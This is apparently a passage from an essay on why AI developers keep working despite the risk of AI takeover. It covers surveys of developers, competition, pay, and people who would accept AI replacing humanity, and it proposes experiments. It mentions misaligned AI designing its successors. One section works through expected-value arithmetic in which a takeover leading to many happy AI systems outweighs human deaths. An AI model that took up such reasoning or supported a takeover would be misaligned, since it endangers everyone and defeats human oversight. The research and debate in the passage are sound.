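In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter warning that AI development could speed up beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signers, who included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. According to Fortune (2026), a central worry was that misaligned AI systems might take over much of the work of designing their successors.

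People who sign such a letter do not treat the total danger as negligible. But the letter does not show how much they think their own work adds to it, and signing did not commit anyone to stop work. An employee could sign because a 10 percent risk of catastrophe is frightening, and still remove a safeguard because they think doing so adds only a one in ten million risk.

### Which risks developers act on

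Developers' actions on risks may reveal more than their estimates. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM who build AI agents, which are systems that use software tools and act with little supervision. All had worked on reducing their products' risks. Each ranked five risks relevant to their own product and explained the order.

The developers mostly prioritized risks to the product. Fourteen considered whether a problem would make the agent do its job badly, 13 whether it would put users off, and 12 how badly the agent could fail after release. They paid less attention to wider harms such as job losses. One gave low priority to the risk of exploiting users' trust because it was "much longer along the road map, not right now".

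Twenty-two developers also mentioned the extra engineering work that precautions required, 12 said that safeguards could make an agent less useful, and nine described time pressure. Fifteen said they had limited responsibility for some risks, often because another team had built the part in question. One, who thought the organisation was responsible for failures beyond a certain point, said, "I'm the tech guy." This sounds like the prison guard who only strapped the prisoner's legs to the chair, though it may also accurately describe the job in a large company. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 57 AI professionals and found that one of their main difficulties was working out who is responsible for AI's effects on society.

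Doubt led the IBM developers to neglect some risks, but they tended to give higher priority to problems that nobody knew how to fix, such as an agent leaking confidential data in unpredictable ways. This fits the insurance experiment in which people took a danger more seriously when its probability was vague.

Developers' answers in the ranking exercise could reflect their incentives rather than a tendency to discount distant, widely spread harms. Customers complain about a broken product and regulators fine companies, while hardly anyone at work rewards a developer for preventing job losses. The exercise also asked about the developers' own products, so it invited answers about those products. To separate discounting from incentives, a company could give developers time and money that they may spend only on preventing harm, and let them choose between protecting a few customers now and protecting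 many strangers from greater harm later. Developers who still chose the customers would be discounting the later harm.

These developers were working on products such as customer-support agents, so their answers provide little direct evidence about takeover. But they do show how an engineer could neglect a serious risk without ever deciding that it is small, because other concerns always rank higher.

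### Doubting that a takeover could happen

The simplest rival explanation is that builders don't believe in the danger. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Authors often described AI in human terms and speculated about tipping points, and few considered the infrastructure and political conditions that AI would depend on. A builder who agrees with this criticism may give a takeover a tiny probability and still weigh its expected harm correctly. The reviewers searched for papers in September 2024, so their criticism doesn't cover later research.

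Sincere doubt can also come from biases unrelated to discounting. People often overestimate their control over events and think they face less risk than their peers. They tend to grow fond of things they see often, and software teams sometimes stick with a failing approach because they have invested so much in it. A developer who has worked on a system for two years could therefore be too confident that it is safe. These biases lead the developer to underestimate the risk, whereas discounting means giving less weight to a risk of known size.

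That difference suggests a way to test whether builders carry on because they doubt the risk or because they discount it. If they doubt it, they should give low estimates even when they have nothing to gain, and change what they do if they come to believe the risk is higher. If they discount it, they will accept a high estimate and carry on as before. Anthropic's head of alignment science gives a high estimate, so doubt clearly isn't the reason in that case, but this doesn't prove discounting, because that person may believe that the work makes a takeover less likely.

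### Expecting the work to do more good than harm

A builder's added risk could be negative. Suppose that the chance of a takeover is 10 percent if a careful company leads the field and 12 percent if a careless one does. An engineer whose work makes it one in a million more likely that the careful company leads reduces the risk by

(12% − 10%) × 1/1,000,000 = 1/50,000,000

which saves 160 lives in expectation. But if the same work also speeds up the whole field and so adds one in ten million to the risk, it costs 800 lives, and the engineer does more harm than good. Nobody can measure either effect, so a builder who wants to keep the job can easily choose figures that favour it.

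Even a builder who is right about this has a reason to join the careful company, not to remove its safeguards. How builders behave when safety and speed conflict is therefore some evidence of whether safety is their motive. People who work on AI to make it safer should keep the safeguard and consider leaving if they learn a rival is more careful. Someone who gives the same justification whatever the company does is probably not acting on it.

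Other builders may accept the risk because they expect great benefits. *Pacing the Frontier* itself says that AI could help create a much better future. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, getting it one day sooner would save about 16,000 lives, which would outweigh the engineer's 800 expected deaths. On these figures, someone who counted every death in full could remove a safeguard to avoid a day's delay and correctly believe that they were saving lives.

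The same figures also justify a great deal of caution. A year's delay would lead to 6 million deaths, less than a tenth of a percent of the world's 8 billion people. If that delay reduced the risk of a takeover that would kill everyone by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save 8 million lives. So a builder who is really weighing benefits against risks should favour long delays that make AI slightly safer, and should be able to say how much risk would be too much.

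Experimenters could ask builders for that limit while varying how many people an accident would kill. Builders who weigh harms against benefits should tolerate much less risk when an accident would kill 8 billion people than when it would kill 8 million. Builders who discount these harms would give about the same limit in both cases.

### Competition between companies

Many builders say they can't slow down alone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes them as choosing between falling behind and risking a loss of control. Pachocki wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, commented that the world is in a deadly race that no one is willing to leave unilaterally.

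If a rival would build the same system a week later, stopping alone changes little, so a company that keeps going may have judged its own effect correctly. This reasoning applies replaceability to companies, so it depends on how quickly and carefully the rival would act. It can also become self-fulfilling, because each company that carries on gives the others a reason to do the same. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues counted competition as a danger in itself and gave it a 16.6 percent chance of leading to catastrophic harm within five years.

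Competition puts real pressure on AI builders, but it is also a convenient excuse because it lets them blame their rivals. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* suggests a pledge that would help to distinguish the pressure from the excuse. Researchers would promise to stop working for some months on making AI more capable, but only if enough of their peers at all the leading companies promised the same. The idea comes partly from synthetic biologists who agreed to halt the research they had pioneered on mirror life because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe.

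Researchers who carry on only because of competition should be willing to sign the pledge, since it would take effect only when their rivals stopped too. Those who think the danger negligible would have no reason to give up months of work. Refusing wouldn't prove that someone was discounting the danger, because they might need the salary or distrust the other signers. Offering to cover lost pay and to check that everyone had stopped would remove both reasons.

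### Pay

A builder might also carry on for the money. Someone who accepts that an act causes 800 expected deaths and does it anyway for a bonus is selfish, but isn't discounting the harm for being uncertain, delayed or spread across many people. They would keep the safeguard if that paid equally well, and telling them more about the risk wouldn't change their decision.

Pay might also affect what people believe about the risk. To test this, researchers could describe the same AI system to builders at several companies and tell some of them that it belongs to their own employer. If builders with valuable shares in their company gave lower estimates of takeover risk when told the system was their employer's, self-interest would be a likely cause. Loyalty could have the same effect, so it would help to compare them with colleagues who own no shares.

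Saeri and colleagues report that their experts thought AI developers and governments were most responsible for reducing the risks, while users and the general public were most exposed. That gap gives developers a selfish reason to accept many kinds of risk. The reason is weaker for a takeover that would kill everyone, since the developers would die too. But the risk one engineer adds is too small to deter someone purely selfish.

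### Wanting AI to replace people

A few people in AI say they would accept being replaced. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an opinion essay, describes two ways of reaching this view. Accelerationists want to maximize intelligence and see superhuman AI as humanity's rightful heir. Some utilitarians, who want to maximize total wellbeing, might prefer a future full of happy AI systems to one run by people. The computer scientist Rich Sutton has said that human extinction would be acceptable if people really were holding the universe back.

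Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that about 5 percent of AI professionals would accept human extinction because they believe AI will be fitter to survive, and about 10 percent because they believe AI will be morally better. These are one person's rough guesses, and accepting extinction is very different from working to bring it about.

A utilitarian ally might support a takeover because of the large numbers involved. Suppose a takeover would kill everyone but lead to a trillion happy AI systems, each of whose lives mattered as much as a human life. A one-in-ten-million chance of this would be worth 100,000 lives, far more than the 800 expected deaths. The ally has counted every death in full and multiplied correctly, so anyone who wanted to change their mind would have to dispute the value or happiness of the AI systems.

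The essay goes further and treats the influence of utilitarians at AI companies as a severe threat, partly because many of them have ties to the effective altruism movement. Those ties are weak evidence of what anyone would do. Schubert and colleagues found that most of the people they recruited through that movement judged human extinction uniquely bad, but the question didn't mention AI successors, so the answers can't rule out the threat. According to the essay, perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction, but they might accept some risk of it for the sake of a better future, which would make them builders rather than allies.

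Raising the stated chance of a takeover would help distinguish allies from everyone else. As the chance rises, allies should become more willing to help, while people who discount the harm should become less willing, even if they respond too weakly.

### Testing people who are asked to help

Most helpers might not work in AI, so surveys of AI researchers can't show how helpers would behave. Experimenters could test this directly by offering people paid work for an AI system and warning them that the work could harm others. They can't expose anyone to a real risk of takeover, but they could put strangers' money at stake.

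Suppose that participants earn a few dollars for a task, and that one of two things happens if they complete it:

- 100 people each lose a dollar for certain
- there is a 1 percent chance that 10,000 people each lose a dollar

The expected loss is $100 for both the certain task and the risky one, so people who judge by expected harm should refuse them equally often. If concern grows as the square root of the number of victims, and people react to that number before allowing for the probability, the certain loss has a weight of 10 and the risky one a weight of 1, so many more people should agree to the risky task. If the order of these steps causes the difference, most of it should disappear in another group told that the risky task costs strangers $100 on average, or a dollar each for 100 people.

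Experimenters could then delay the loss while keeping everything else the same, or let participants choose whether to find out if the AI system is safe. They would also need to ask whether participants believed the warning, since someone who thinks the losses are fake has no harm to discount. Even a clear result would only cover small losses that strangers can easily bear, and a person who would risk strangers' money for a few dollars might still refuse to risk strangers' lives.
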